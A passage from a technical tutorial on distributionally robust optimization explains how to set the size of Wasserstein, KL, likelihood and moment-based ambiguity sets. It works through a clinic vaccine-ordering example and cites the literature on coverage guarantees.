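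The targeted set's main strength may be that it handles awkward data. Only the single-plan bound depends on how the records arose, so the analyst can replace it without changing the rest. Versions exist for outliers, missing records, records that depend on each other, and tails heavier than Gao's theorem or Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's formula allows. When records form a Markov chain, in which each day depends on the one before, $g$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)}$, where $\lambda$ measures how slowly the influence of past days fades. At $\lambda=0.5$ this raises the radius by about 73%. The heavy-tailed version again contains unspecified constants. In experiments on inventory with heavy-tailed demand and on regression with outliers, the method performed well out of sample compared with existing methods.

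Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep the Wasserstein distance but divide the space of outcomes into regions, each with its own transport budget. This prevents the worst-case distribution from using the entire budget on the few outcomes that are worst for a plan, as it can in an ordinary ball. If sampling errors are spread fairly evenly over the regions, the concentrated distributions this excludes were implausible anyway.

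The test places two fire stations, each responsible for one part of a city, using 100 recorded incidents. At 70% coverage, the ordinary ball needs a radius of 0.319, while the divided set needs budgets of 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. Each budget is smaller than 0.319, but they add up to 0.404, so the gain comes from where transport may happen, not from a smaller total. Over 100 simulated data sets, the divided set led to a lower true cost than the ball in 93% for one station and 68% for the other.

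Papagoudis and Boskos have no concentration bound for these budgets yet, so they find the budgets by simulation. They assume that the true distribution belongs to a known family, draw many data sets from each member, and record how large the set must be to contain that member with the required frequency. They then take the largest size over the family. The same procedure works for an ordinary ball, and for the clinic it could replace the 19.2 doses with a value much closer to typical errors. However, coverage then depends on the assumed family. In the fire station test, the family consisted of mixtures of three known uniform distributions, with each weight within 0.1 of one third, and the true distribution was its central member. In a real city, planners can't be sure that the family contains the true distribution, so the test probably makes both sets look better than they would be in practice.

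The third approach corrects the centre of the set as well as its shape. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* starts from a predictive model that gives a full distribution of outcomes for each situation, such as the length of a power outage given the weather. Held-out records reveal where the model puts too much probability and where too little. From these errors the method estimates a map that moves outcomes to where they should be, and it applies the map to every distribution in the ball. The radius for coverage $1-\alpha$ has the same form as the clinic's, a range times a gap between distribution functions:

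$$\varepsilon=(\text{range})\times\left[r_n(\alpha/2)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2M}}\right].$$

The first term bounds the error in the estimated correction. The second comes from representing the model by $M$ simulated scenarios, and simulating more of them can make it as small as needed. With 10,000 scenarios and a range of 100 doses, the second term adds 1.5 doses at 95% coverage.

This approach removes a minimum radius that more data cannot reduce. If an analyst fits a normal distribution to skewed demand, the fitted distribution converges as records accumulate, but it remains some fixed distance from the true one. Any ball around it needs at least that radius to contain the true distribution. A correction estimated without assuming normality can remove the gap. The theorem covers only a single bounded outcome, with continuous distribution functions and independent calibration records.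 The user must also supply $r_n$, in practice by bootstrap, so the finite-sample guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

Because the radius in the experiments came from validation data rather than the formula, the experiments test the shape of the set more than the theorem. On synthetic data, the corrected set led to lower regret than ordinary Wasserstein balls when the model had the wrong variance or tail, and the gain was largest when the model omitted rare high outcomes. When the only error was a shift in the mean, refitting the model eventually did about as well. On eleven years of outage records from an electric utility in Indianapolis, the corrected set kept regret lower and steadier than ordinary balls did over most of the test period, including for the longest 5% of outages.

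## Setting a KL radius

A Wasserstein radius is a distance in the units of the data, whereas a KL radius measures evidence. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. If $n$ independent records have the empirical distribution $\hat P$, then for any candidate distribution $Q$

$$\frac{\text{probability of the records under }Q}{\text{probability of the records under }\hat P}=e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

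For the clinic's six records and the outbreak distribution, the divergence is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105 nats, and the ratio equals the probability of six days without an outbreak, which is 53%. The order of the arguments in the divergence matters a great deal, and the formula puts $\hat P$ first.

### Which distribution comes first

With outcomes $i=1,\dots,k$, nominal probabilities $\hat p_i$ and candidate probabilities $q_i$, the conditions for the KL ball and the likelihood set are

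$$\text{KL ball: }\ \sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i}\le r,\qquad\text{likelihood set: }\ \sum_i \hat p_i\log\frac{\hat p_i}{q_i}\le r.$$

No distribution in the KL ball gives probability to an outcome absent from the data, because its divergence would be infinite. With $n$ distinct records, the ball stops growing once its radius reaches $\log n$ nats, the divergence of a distribution that puts all its probability on one record. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives this limit as 7.60 nats for 2,000 records.

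In the likelihood set, an unseen outcome adds nothing to the divergence sum. Giving it probability raises the divergence only by lowering the probabilities of the observed outcomes. For a given total share $u$ moved to unseen outcomes, the divergence is smallest when the observed probabilities all shrink in proportion, and it then equals $-\log(1-u)$. Unseen outcomes can therefore receive a total probability of at most $1-e^{-r}$.

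This agrees with the frequentist limit on the outbreak rate, which was 39% after the clinic's six days without an outbreak. After $n$ such days the 95% limit is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$ (the rule of three). A radius of $r=\log(1/0.05)/n$ gives exactly this limit. The same radius still works if outbreaks did occur because, by Chernoff's inequality, the resulting upper limit on the rate of any one event is too low on at most 5% of data sets.

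The direction of the KL divergence changes what the clinic orders. At a radius of 0.105, the likelihood set just contains the outbreak distribution. The planner orders 70, the best order under that distribution, and reports a robust value of 32.4 against a true cost of 31.5. At the rule-of-three radius of 0.5, the order rises to 80 and the robust value to 51.9. The KL ball gives too low a robust value at every radius. These results depend on the clinic listing 100 doses as a possible demand even though no record shows it.

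An analyst who prefers the KL ball can change its centre instead. One method in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* centres the ball on a Bayesian predictive distribution, which can give probability to outcomes that have not occurred. But a fitted centre can cause a different problem. The worst-case cost over the KL ball equals

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[e^{h(x,Z)/\lambda}\big]\right\},$$

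and the expectation is infinite for every $\lambda$ if costs have a heavy tail, such as a lognormal one. The robust value is then infinite at every positive radius.

### A radius that covers the true distribution

Suppose the clinic classifies ten days as 3 quiet, 2 busy and 5 ordinary, and wants an ambiguity set with 90% coverage.

The usual calibration comes from Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013). As the number of records grows, $2n$ times the divergence between the empirical and true distributions approaches a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, one for each probability that is free to vary. The radius is therefore

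$$r=\frac{\chi^2_{k-1,\,1-\beta}}{2n},$$

where the numerator is the $1-\beta$ quantile. For the clinic it is 4.61/20, or 0.23 nats.

A bound that holds for every sample size comes from counting types, meaning the different empirical distributions that $n$ records can produce. There are at most $(n+1)^{k-1}$ of them, since the last count follows from the others. Each type $p'$ has a probability of at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(p'\|P)}$. Adding up the types whose divergence exceeds $r$ gives

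$$\Pr\{\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)>r\}\le(n+1)^{k-1}e^{-nr},\qquad r=\frac{(k-1)\log(n+1)+\log(1/\beta)}{n}.$$

This gives the clinic a radius of 0.71 nats. *From Data to Decisions* uses the simpler exponent $k$, which gives 0.95. The difference between 0.23 and 0.71 is large in practice. Quiet days made up 30% of the sample, and the likelihood set allows their true share to be as high as 63% at a radius of 0.23 and 84% at 0.71.

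With only ten records, analysts can check the coverage by adding up probabilities. If the three types of day are equally likely, the likelihood set has 90.7% coverage with the chi-squared radius and 99.9% with the type-counting radius. If the probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, the likelihood set has 97.3% coverage with the chi-squared radius, but the KL ball has at most 15% coverage at any radius, because only 15% of samples include all three types. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* gives a formula for the exact coverage of the likelihood set at every sample size, so analysts with larger problems don't need to rely on the limit either.

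Other papers have tightened the finite-sample bound. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, improve on type counting for every number of records and outcomes, with the largest gains when there are many outcomes. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (2019) compares the divergence with a gamma distribution, which leads to the bound

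$$\Pr\{\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)\ge r\}\le e^{-nr}\left(\frac{e\,n\,r}{k-1}\right)^{k-1}\quad\text{for }r>\frac{k-1}{n}.$$

| Method | 3 outcomes, 10 records, 90% | 100 outcomes, 1,000 records, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Type counting, $(n+1)^{k-1}$ | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Type counting, exact number of types | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Gamma bound | 0.67 | 0.125 |
| Chi-squared, $k-1$ degrees of freedom | 0.23 | 0.062 |
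| Chi-squared, 1 degree of freedom | 0.14 | 0.002 |

With ten records, the gamma bound gives a radius no smaller than an exact count of the types does, but with a thousand records, its radius is less than half as large. The remaining factor of two is there because the gamma distribution in the bound has shape $k-1$, while the limiting distribution in *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) has shape $(k-1)/2$.

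The radii in every row of the table but the last depend on $k$, which must count outcomes that nobody has seen. If the clinic treats each whole number of doses from 0 to 100 as an outcome, the chi-squared formula gives a radius of 10.4 nats for six records. The likelihood set then includes distributions that put more than 99.99% of the probability on unseen outcomes. Grouping demand into fewer classes reduces the radius, but the coverage then applies only to the class probabilities.

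### What the radius adds to the robust value

For a small radius, the penalty depends on the spread of the costs. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives this for the KL ball. The worst-case distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta h}$, where $h$ is the cost and $\beta$ here controls how strongly the distribution favors expensive outcomes. Let

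$$\psi(\beta)=\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}[e^{\beta h}].$$

The reweighted distribution has an expected cost of $\psi'(\beta)$ and a divergence of $\beta\psi'(\beta)-\psi(\beta)$ from the nominal one. If the nominal cost has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then for small $\beta$

$$\psi'(\beta)\approx\mu+\beta\sigma^2,\qquad \beta\psi'(\beta)-\psi(\beta)\approx\tfrac12\beta^2\sigma^2.$$

Setting the divergence equal to $r$ gives $\beta\approx\sqrt{2r}/\sigma$, so the worst-case cost is

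$$\mu+\sqrt{2r\sigma^2}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\sigma^2}\,r+\dots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the third central moment, which is positive when a few outcomes are much more expensive than the rest. The penalty grows with the square root of the radius, so a radius four times as large only doubles it. It also depends on the plan. In the newsvendor problem without a limit on demand, a Wasserstein radius adds the same amount to every order, but a KL radius adds more to orders whose costs vary more.

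For the clinic's order of 60, the mean cost over the records is 20 and the variance is 175. At a radius of 0.105, the first two terms give 26.1, close to the exact worst case of 26.0 over the KL ball. The worst case over the likelihood set is 34.6, because that set includes a demand of 100. The square-root term is the same for both sets only if every possible outcome appears in the data. Even then, the skewness term is twice as large for the likelihood set.

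Using the same kind of expansion, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) find in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that a little robustness clearly reduces the variance of a plan's reward on new data, while the effect on the average reward is almost an order of magnitude smaller. When they choose the amount of robustness by bootstrap, it is typically much smaller than the amount implied by a 90% or 95% confidence level.

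In a Bayesian model, the posterior over the parameter may be wrong, and so may the distribution of outcomes for a given parameter. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives each its own radius, so the analyst can use a larger one for whichever is more doubtful. The paper expands the worst-case expected cost in the two radii. For KL and other smooth divergences, the sensitivity to the outcome distribution is the standard deviation of the cost at a given parameter value, and the sensitivity to the posterior is the standard deviation of the expected cost across parameter values.

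### One expected cost needs one degree of freedom

A radius with $k-1$ degrees of freedom is large enough to cover every probability in the distribution at once, but a certificate for one plan needs a much smaller radius. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compared $k-1$ degrees of freedom with one on a newsvendor problem with a fixed order and 30 demand records. The range of expected costs over the likelihood set was meant to contain the true expected cost on 95% of data sets. With $k-1$ degrees of freedom, it did so on 99.6% of data sets for five possible demands and on practically all of them for ten or more. With one degree of freedom, coverage stayed between 94% and about 95% as the number of possible demands rose from five to twenty.

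A plan's expected cost is a single parameter. With 100 outcomes and 1,000 records, the true distribution is typically about 99/2,000, or 0.05 nats, from the empirical one. Most of that divergence comes from errors that don't change the plan's expected cost. Among distributions with the true expected cost, the one nearest the empirical distribution is typically only about 1/2,000 nats away. By Owen's empirical likelihood theorem (1988), $2n$ times this smaller divergence approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom as the number of records $n$ grows, however many outcomes there are.

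The 95% radius is therefore $3.84/(2n)$, or 0.002 nats for 1,000 records, compared with 0.062 for coverage. In the expansion, this radius adds $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ to the average cost, the same margin as in an ordinary confidence interval. The coverage radius adds 5.7 times as much. The set with the smaller radius is reliable even though it almost never contains the true distribution of 100 outcomes.

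The radius can be smaller still if only an upper limit matters. In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) show that the 90% quantile, 2.71, is enough for a one-sided 95% guarantee, which gives a radius of $1.35/n$. The guarantee is for the cost of the best possible plan and is exact in large samples if only one plan is best. Under their conditions, the chosen plan then settles close to the best one, so the radius also works for the certificate.

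The optimizer's curse returns when plans have nearly equal true costs. Suppose ten plans have the same true cost, with independent and equally variable sampling errors. The planner picks the plan with the lowest robust value, so the certificate holds only if none of the ten robust values is below the true cost. If each robust value has a 95% chance of being high enough, the certificate holds with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Raising the radius from $1.35/n$ to $3.3/n$ restores this to 95%. With 1,000 records, the larger radius is 0.0033 nats, still far below 0.062.

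For a continuous range of plans, Lam replaces the chi-squared quantile with a larger number $u$ that makes the guarantee hold for all plans at once. With one decision variable, $u$ approximately solves

$$\Pr\{\chi^2_1\ge u\}+\frac{L}{\pi}e^{-u/2}=\beta,$$

where $L$ measures how much the pattern of sampling errors changes from one end of the range of plans to the other. If $L=0$, all plans share the same errors and $u$ is 3.84 at the 95% level. If $L=3$, it is about 6.4, so the radius rises from $1.92/n$ to $3.2/n$. The increase depends on how much the plans differ and not on the number of outcomes.

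Duchi and colleagues show that when records depend on each other, the long-run variance of the costs, which accounts for correlation between records, replaces the ordinary variance in the limit. The analyst can correct for this by multiplying the radius by the ratio of the long-run variance to the ordinary variance. If the correlation between daily costs is 0.5 one day apart and halves with each further day, the ratio is 3. Using the uncorrected one-sided radius would then reduce a nominal 95% guarantee to about 83%.

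These results are asymptotic, and coverage falls somewhat below its target in small samples. With continuous demand, Lam's interval contained the true cost on 92% of data sets with 20 records and about 94.5% of those with 50. The shortfall is larger when a rare event accounts for most of the cost.

### When the likelihood set is the least conservative choice

*From Data to Decisions* explains when a KL-type set is better than any other method. It compares all rules that predict each plan's cost as a continuous function of the observed frequencies, whether they use a different ambiguity set or none at all. The rules must also meet a requirement: under every possible true distribution, the probability of predicting too low a cost must fall at least as fast as $e^{-nr}$ as the number of records $n$ grows. Among the rules that meet it, the worst case over the likelihood set of radius $r$ gives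 the lowest predicted cost for every plan and every set of frequencies.

The proof assumes that a rival rule predicts a lower cost for some frequencies $p'$. Moving the worst-case distribution in the likelihood set around $p'$ slightly toward $p'$ brings its divergence below $r$ but keeps its expected cost above the rival's prediction. If this were the true distribution, the probability of frequencies close to $p'$ would fall more slowly than $e^{-nr}$, and the rival's prediction would be too low each time they occurred. The rival therefore violates the requirement.

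The theorem also applies to the robust value of the plan the planner chooses. Searching over plans doesn't slow the exponential rate, because the robust value of any plan can be too low only if the true distribution lies outside the set. The result requires independent records and finitely many outcomes, and it holds for the likelihood set but not the KL ball.

The radius in this theorem stays fixed as $n$ grows. With a radius of 0.01 nats, the penalty remains about 14% of the standard deviation of the cost however many records the analyst collects. A radius for a fixed 95% confidence level shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the theorem does not cover that case. *From Data to Decisions* acknowledges that a chi-squared distance does equally well under other definitions of optimality for shrinking sets.

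The exponential rate is also a poor guide to reliability at moderate sample sizes. With a radius of 0.01 nats, $e^{-nr}$ falls to 5% after 300 records, but the finite-sample bound includes a factor of $(n+1)^k$. With three outcomes, the bound reaches 5% only after about 2,670 records. The theorem is a good reason to choose the likelihood set when a planner has a lot of data and needs very high reliability, but a weaker one when there are fifty records and the target is 95%.

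### What a radius means for rare disasters

A given KL radius allows proportionally much larger changes to small probabilities than to large ones. The table shows how far the probability of one event can rise within a radius of 0.01 nats.

| Nominal probability | Highest in the KL ball | Highest in the likelihood set |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.82% | 1.35% |
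| 0.01% | 0.38% | 1.05% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00% |

If a disaster costs 1 million and has a nominal probability of 0.1%, its expected cost is 1,000. Even a KL radius as small as 0.01 raises the worst-case expected cost to about 8,200, because it allows the disaster to be about eight times as likely. The square-root formula underestimates the worst-case probability, giving 0.55% instead of the exact 0.82%. Adding the skewness term gives 0.88%, which is much closer.

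If the true probability of the disaster is 0.1%, 37% of samples of 1,000 records contain no disaster. For those samples, every distribution in the KL ball gives the disaster zero probability, however large the radius. If the disaster accounts for most of a plan's true cost, the certificate can be false on more than a third of data sets, whatever the nominal confidence level.

The likelihood set avoids this problem, but its radius can still be too small. With no disasters on record, the one-sided radius of $1.35/n$ allows a disaster rate of up to about $1.35/n$. If the true rate is slightly higher, there is about a 26% chance that the data will contain no disasters and the set will understate the rate. A nominal 95% guarantee can therefore hold only 74% of the time. The rule-of-three radius, $3/n$, keeps the 95% guarantee for the rate of a single event, so it is the safer minimum when a plan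 depends heavily on something that has not yet happened.

An analyst can also start from the disaster rate that the plan should withstand. The likelihood set needs a radius of $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, to allow an unseen disaster a rate of 1%. The KL ball needs a radius of 0.014 to raise a disaster's rate from a nominal 0.1% to 1%. A disaster rate is often easier to discuss than a number of nats. So is the detection error probability, which is the chance that someone using the data would pick the wrong one of two models.

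Rare extremes cause the opposite difficulty for Wasserstein balls, which can move probability to a distant disaster and make the plan too cautious. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) combines the two measures into

$$(1-\theta)\,W+\theta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $\theta$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and calibrates the radius by bootstrap. Adding the divergence limits how much the worst-case distribution can raise the probability of an extreme event. However, $W$ has the units of its transport cost and KL is in nats, so the same $\theta$ means something different if the analyst changes the units. It also matters which distribution comes first. The paper puts the candidate first, so any positive $\theta$ rules out disasters to which the nominal distribution gives no probability.

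## Setting the size of a moment-based set

The standard moment-based set comes from Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*. It can include a demand of 100 even if no record shows one. For a single uncertain quantity, its two conditions reduce to

$$|\mathbb E_Q[Z]-\hat\mu|\le\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,\hat\sigma,\qquad \mathbb E_Q[(Z-\hat\mu)^2]\le\gamma_2\,\hat\sigma^2,$$

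where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the records. If $\gamma_1$ is 0.04, the true mean may differ from the estimate by up to a fifth of a standard deviation. With several quantities, the same two limits apply to every weighted sum of them, so the mean lies inside an ellipsoid.

### Formulas for the two sizes

Delage and Ye derive both sizes from the number of records $n$, the dimension $m$, the allowed failure probability $\beta$ and a support bound $R$. The bound is the greatest distance of any possible outcome from the true mean, in standard deviations. In several dimensions, it means that $(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\le R^2$ for every outcome $z$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the true mean and covariance. Let

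$$a=\frac{R^2}{\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt{1-\frac{m}{R^4}}+\sqrt{\log\frac4\beta}\right),\qquad b=\frac{R^2}{n}\left(2+\sqrt{2\log\frac2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Here $a$ limits the relative error in the covariance, and $b$ limits the squared error in the mean. If $a+b<1$, the set has coverage of at least $1-\beta$ with

$$\gamma_1=\frac{b}{1-a-b},\qquad \gamma_2=\frac{1+b}{1-a-b}.$$

The denominator allows for an estimated covariance that is too small. If $a+b$ is 1 or more, the theorem provides no set at all.

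Under the clinic's outbreak distribution, demand has a mean of 53.5 and a standard deviation of 20.3. A demand of 100 is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so $R=2.3$. At 95% confidence, the formulas need at least 468 days of records. With 500 days, $\gamma_2$ is about 30, which allows more spread than any distribution between 0 and 100 can have, so the planner orders 80, the same as with no records. With 2,500 days that match the true distribution exactly, $\gamma_1$ is 0.075 and $\gamma_2$ is 1.66. The planner then orders 77 and reports a robust value of 51.4, compared with 42.4 for the Wasserstein radius from the same number of days.

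The clinic could not have calculated $R$, because $R$ depends on the unknown true mean and covariance. Any report of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ from this theorem should therefore include the assumed $R$. The number of records needed grows roughly as $R^4$, so even a small change in $R$ can change that number substantially.

*Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) calculated the sizes at 90% confidence for two independent normal quantities, cut off at a distance of 9.2 from the mean. It compared the formulas with a bootstrap, which resamples the records with replacement and measures how far the mean and covariance move. *Data-driven distributionally robust LQR with multiplicative noise* (Coppens, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2019) proved bounds with explicit constants that replace $R$ with an assumption of light tails. The table applies these bounds, converted to the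 form above, to the same case.

| Records | Delage and Ye: $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ | Coppens and colleagues: $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ | Bootstrap: $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no valid set | no valid set | 0.061, 1.45 |
| 500 | no valid set | 0.53, 21 | 0.012, 1.15 |
| 50,000 | no valid set | 0.0003, 1.10 | 0.0001, 1.015 |
| 100,000 | 0.083, 5.04 | 0.0001, 1.07 | 0.00006, 1.010 |

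Delage and Ye's formulas require about 64,400 records to give a valid set, while the light-tail bounds require about 460. The bootstrap gives far smaller sets at every sample size, but their coverage is only approximate, and the bootstrap cannot account for an outbreak that does not appear in the records.

Higher dimensions are less of a problem here than for a Wasserstein ball. For the group of ten clinics with independent demands spread evenly between 0 and 100, $R^2$ is 30, and the formulas require about 9,900 days of data at 95% confidence. That is a lot, but the requirement grows with the square of the number of clinics rather than exponentially, so doubling the number of clinics roughly quadruples it.

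### Scarf's order and the role of each size

Scarf's 1958 rule gives the best order when the planner knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand. Among all distributions with these moments, the expected shortage for an order of $x$ is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(x-\mu)^2}-(x-\mu)\right).$$

If each dose short costs $s$ and each dose left over costs $w$, minimizing the resulting worst-case cost gives

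$$x=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac sw}-\sqrt{\frac ws}\right),\qquad\text{robust value}=\sigma\sqrt{sw}.$$

For the clinic, with costs of 4 and 1, the order is $\mu+0.75\sigma$ and the robust value is $2\sigma$. In the worst-case distribution, demand is half a standard deviation below the mean on 80% of days and two standard deviations above it on the other 20%.

The Delage–Ye set changes this rule only by replacing $\sigma$ with $\sqrt{\gamma_2}\,\hat\sigma$. $\gamma_1$ has no effect on the order or the robust value. The second condition limits spread around the estimated mean, so a distribution with a different mean can have less variance, and in the newsvendor problem shifting the mean in this way never makes the worst case worse. For the clinic's six records, the planner therefore orders $48.3+10.3\sqrt{\gamma_2}$ and reports a robust value of $27.5\sqrt{\gamma_2}$, as long as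 $\gamma_2$ stays below about 3.5 and the ceiling on demand has no effect.

The certificate first holds at $\gamma_2=1.51$, where the order is 61. The set does not contain the outbreak distribution until $\gamma_1$ reaches 0.14 and $\gamma_2$ reaches 2.31. At those values, the order is 64, the robust value is 41.8 and the true cost is 33.0.

Underestimating the spread can be the main danger in other problems too. Coppens and colleagues consider a controller for a system whose state grows or shrinks by a random factor at each step. Control effort is heavily penalized, so the optimal controller uses only slightly more than the estimated noise seems to require. If the variance estimate is more than about 6% too low, the controller fails to stabilize the system. With 500 normally distributed records, this happens on 17% of data sets. Multiplying the estimate by 1.11, the ordinary 95% allowance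 for a normal variance, would reduce the failure rate to about 0.5%.

### More data do not reveal the shape

As records accumulate, $\gamma_1$ tends to 0 and $\gamma_2$ tends to 1. Unlike a shrinking Wasserstein ball, the set still contains every distribution with the right mean and covariance. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014) describes this as a weakness of the statistical test behind the set, because however many records there are, the test is no more likely to reject a wrong distribution with the right moments than to reject the true one.

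A moment set can lead to a very good plan but a poor budget forecast. If the clinic knew the mean of 53.5 and the standard deviation of 20.3 exactly, Scarf's rule would give an order of 69, with a true cost of 31.8 a day, close to the lowest possible cost of 31.5. The robust value would be 40.5, which is 27% above the plan's true cost, and more records would not lower it.

The gap is much larger for rare events. Cantelli's inequality, which Karayel and Tan (2023), in *Concentration Inequalities*, include in a library of computer-checked proofs, limits the chance of exceeding the mean by $k$ standard deviations:

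$$\Pr\{Z\ge\mu+k\sigma\}\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

When only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are known, the probability of a value at least three standard deviations above the mean can be as high as 10%, compared with 0.13% under a normal distribution. A distribution that puts 10% of its probability at $\mu+3\sigma$ and 90% at $\mu-\sigma/3$ reaches this limit. To keep the chance of an overflow below 1%, a planner needs a margin of 2.3 standard deviations under a normal distribution and 9.9 under the moment set. To keep it below 0.1%, the margins are 3.1 and 31.6.

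Sampling error adds little to this. With the bootstrap sizes for 100 records in the table above, the worst-case chance of exceeding the estimated mean by three estimated standard deviations is 15.5%, and unlimited data would lower it only to 10%. An analyst who finds a moment-based plan too cautious may therefore gain more from adding information about the distribution's shape than from collecting more records to reduce $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Knowing that the distribution has a single peak, for example, lowers the 10% to 4.4%.

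For some costs, the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* proves that the robust value converges to the true optimum if the cost is a quadratic function of the uncertain quantities, because the expected cost then depends only on their means, variances and covariances. The result uses a version of the set that also bounds the covariance from below. It doesn't apply to the clinic's cost, which isn't quadratic because it has a kink at the order quantity.

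### The link to Wasserstein balls

The Gelbrich distance measures how far apart two pairs of means and covariances are:

$$G^2=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_2^{1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_2^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right).$$

In one dimension, this is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. For two normal distributions, it equals the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance, the version that measures moves by their root mean square. For any other pair, it is never larger than that square. *Exactly or Approximately Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fact in another form. If the nominal distribution is normal, replacing any other distribution with the normal one that has the same moments never increases its distance from the nominal one.

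The set of all distributions within Gelbrich distance $\varepsilon$ of the estimated moments therefore contains the Wasserstein-2 ball of radius $\varepsilon$. An analyst who has a valid Wasserstein-2 radius can reuse it for the moment set without losing coverage. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) shows that the worst-case risk over the Gelbrich set is then an upper bound on the worst-case risk over the ball. The outbreak distribution is 10.5 doses from the clinic's records in Wasserstein-2 distance but only 8.3 in Gelbrich distance.

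A radius set directly for the moments can be smaller still in high dimensions. With light tails and a nonsingular covariance matrix, errors in the mean and covariance shrink as $n^{-1/2}$ in any fixed dimension. *Harmonizing SAA and DRO* (2025) uses the Gelbrich distance to calibrate a compromise between the empirical distribution and a moment set. A weight controls the size of the combined set, and the paper chooses this weight based on the number of records so that the set contains the true distribution with a finite-sample guarantee.

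### When to trust a moment set

Moment sets suit a planner who has few records but reliable moments from another source. If a regional health authority gave the clinic an accurate mean and standard deviation, the clinic would do better using them in Scarf's rule than relying on its own six records, which lead to an order of 60 and a true cost of 34. The moments would also have to describe the days ahead, including outbreaks. In finance, *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* cites the view that the mean and covariance are all that analysts can reasonably extract from return data, but warns against treating them as exact. Planners treat them as exact when they use the "Chebyshev" set in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which fixes both.

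Another reason to choose such a set is that the planning problem is often practical to solve. Delage and Ye showed that planners can solve it efficiently for a wide range of cost functions, and the newsvendor problem can be solved with a formula. Allowing for uncertain moments need not add much computation. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) replaces exact moments with intervals when calculating failure probabilities. In a simple example, this added some variables and linear constraints but did not significantly increase computing time, although larger systems are expected to be harder.

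Heavy tails make the variance estimate unreliable. Its relative standard error is about $\sqrt{(\kappa-1)/n}$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. With 500 records, the error is 6% for a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3, but 24% for a kurtosis of 30. If the true variance is infinite, no value of $\gamma_2$ is large enough for the set to contain the true distribution.

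Covariance estimates cause problems when the quantities are almost perfectly correlated or when there are few records per dimension. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) warns that a nearly singular sample covariance can make $R$, and with it the ellipsoid for the mean, very large. An exactly singular covariance has the opposite effect, because $\gamma_2$ multiplies the estimate and so gives no allowance in a direction in which the records never vary. For example, if 1,000 records contain no disaster, the estimated variance of the disaster indicator is zero, and so is any multiple of it. Coppens and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the variance in every direction. Bertsimas and colleagues also study a set, based on work by Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, that avoids this problem by adding its allowance to the covariance.

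The set is also a poor choice when most of the cost comes from the far tail. If the clinic's shortage penalty were 99 instead of 4, Scarf's rule with no ceiling on demand would order 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 under a normal distribution. The extra stock protects against tail shapes that the records may already contradict. Many of these shapes are removed if the distributions must also lie in a Wasserstein ball, and the combined set does converge to the true distribution as the ball shrinks.

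## Tuning the radius on held-out data

The planner can tune the radius by trying several values on held-out data and keeping the one that performs best. The tuned radius is often much smaller than one from a formula, because the formula's radius has to protect against every distribution that its assumptions allow. Most tuning procedures work for Wasserstein, KL and moment-based sets alike, because they only require solving the planning problem again for each candidate size. The guarantee for the chosen radius depends on what the test measures.

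| Procedure | What it measures | Goal it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Each plan's cost on one set of unseen records | Low true cost |
| k-fold cross-validation | The same, with every record taking a turn as unseen | Low true cost |
| Bootstrap of mean and variance | Average and spread of each plan's results | Low and steady true cost |
| Bootstrap of the certificate | How often the robust value exceeds the cost on left-out records | Reliability |
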